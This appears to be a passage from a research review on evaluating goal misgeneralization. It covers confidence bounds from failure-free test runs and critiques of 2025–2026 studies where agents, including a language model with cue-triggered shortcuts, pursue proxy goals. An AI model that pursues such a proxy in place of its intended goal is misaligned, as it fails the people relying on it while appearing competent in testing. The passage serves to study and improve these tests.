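Suppose the robot completes 300 independent test runs and never chooses the lit ward. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.99%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a million deliveries would include about 10,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

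The bound covers only the distribution of situations that the tester sampled. Three hundred runs with misplaced lights give no bound for open doors or for another hospital. If the tester divided the 300 runs equally among the three tests with lights, the bound for each test would be about 3%. Runs in which the robot gets lost don't count toward the bound, because they provide no evidence about its goal. If 60 of the 300 runs ended that way, the bound from the other 240 would be 1.2%.

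The bound also applies to only one robot, whereas a claim about a method covers every robot the method might produce. If ten separately trained robots all pass, up to 26% of training runs could still produce a robot that would fail. To show with 95% confidence that bad agents are rarer than the one in 512 that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, a tester would need to test about 1,500 agents and have every one pass.

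### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* has the closest existing design. In each of its games, one generator makes levels where the goal and the proxy agree, and another makes levels where they conflict. Ordinary training and the regret-based methods draw on the same mixture of these levels. In the main experiments, the program that edits levels can't turn an agreeing level into a conflicting one, so the regret-based methods have no extra source of conflicting levels.

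The evaluation also measures competence. The ordinarily trained agents that failed scored high in levels where the goals agreed, and scored high on the proxy where the goals conflicted, so incompetence does not explain their failure. Some test levels were impossible to solve, so even an agent with the right goal could not get a perfect score. Agents trained only on conflicting levels show what score to expect from such an agent.

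For one maze layout, the experiments measured performance with the cheese in 122 positions. The better methods worked in more of them, which is a warning that an agent can have the right goal in some places and not in others.

The design has two main weaknesses. The researchers chose the proxies themselves, one per game, and the most successful version of their method needed the exact best score for each level.

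Brown and Young have a good scoring scheme. They ran each agent 100 times with each pair of objects and recorded whether it reached one object, the other or neither within 200 steps. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that never appeared in training. The "neither" score doesn't separate agents that got lost from agents that avoided both objects. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training plan and didn't test any method of preventing goal misgeneralization.

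Yang and colleagues asked the same questions with and without each cue, and used the untrained model and models trained without the cue as controls. They also swapped the cues between the two kinds of task. Code-related tags on the factual questions raised the search rate on maths problems by at most 3.5 points, so a tester who tried only those tags would have missed most of the problem. The shortcut disappeared when the share of cue-bearing examples that were factual questions fell from 80% to 70%, but they trained only one model per condition, so we can't tell how firm that threshold is.

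In all three evaluations, the people who designed the experiments also chose the proxies.
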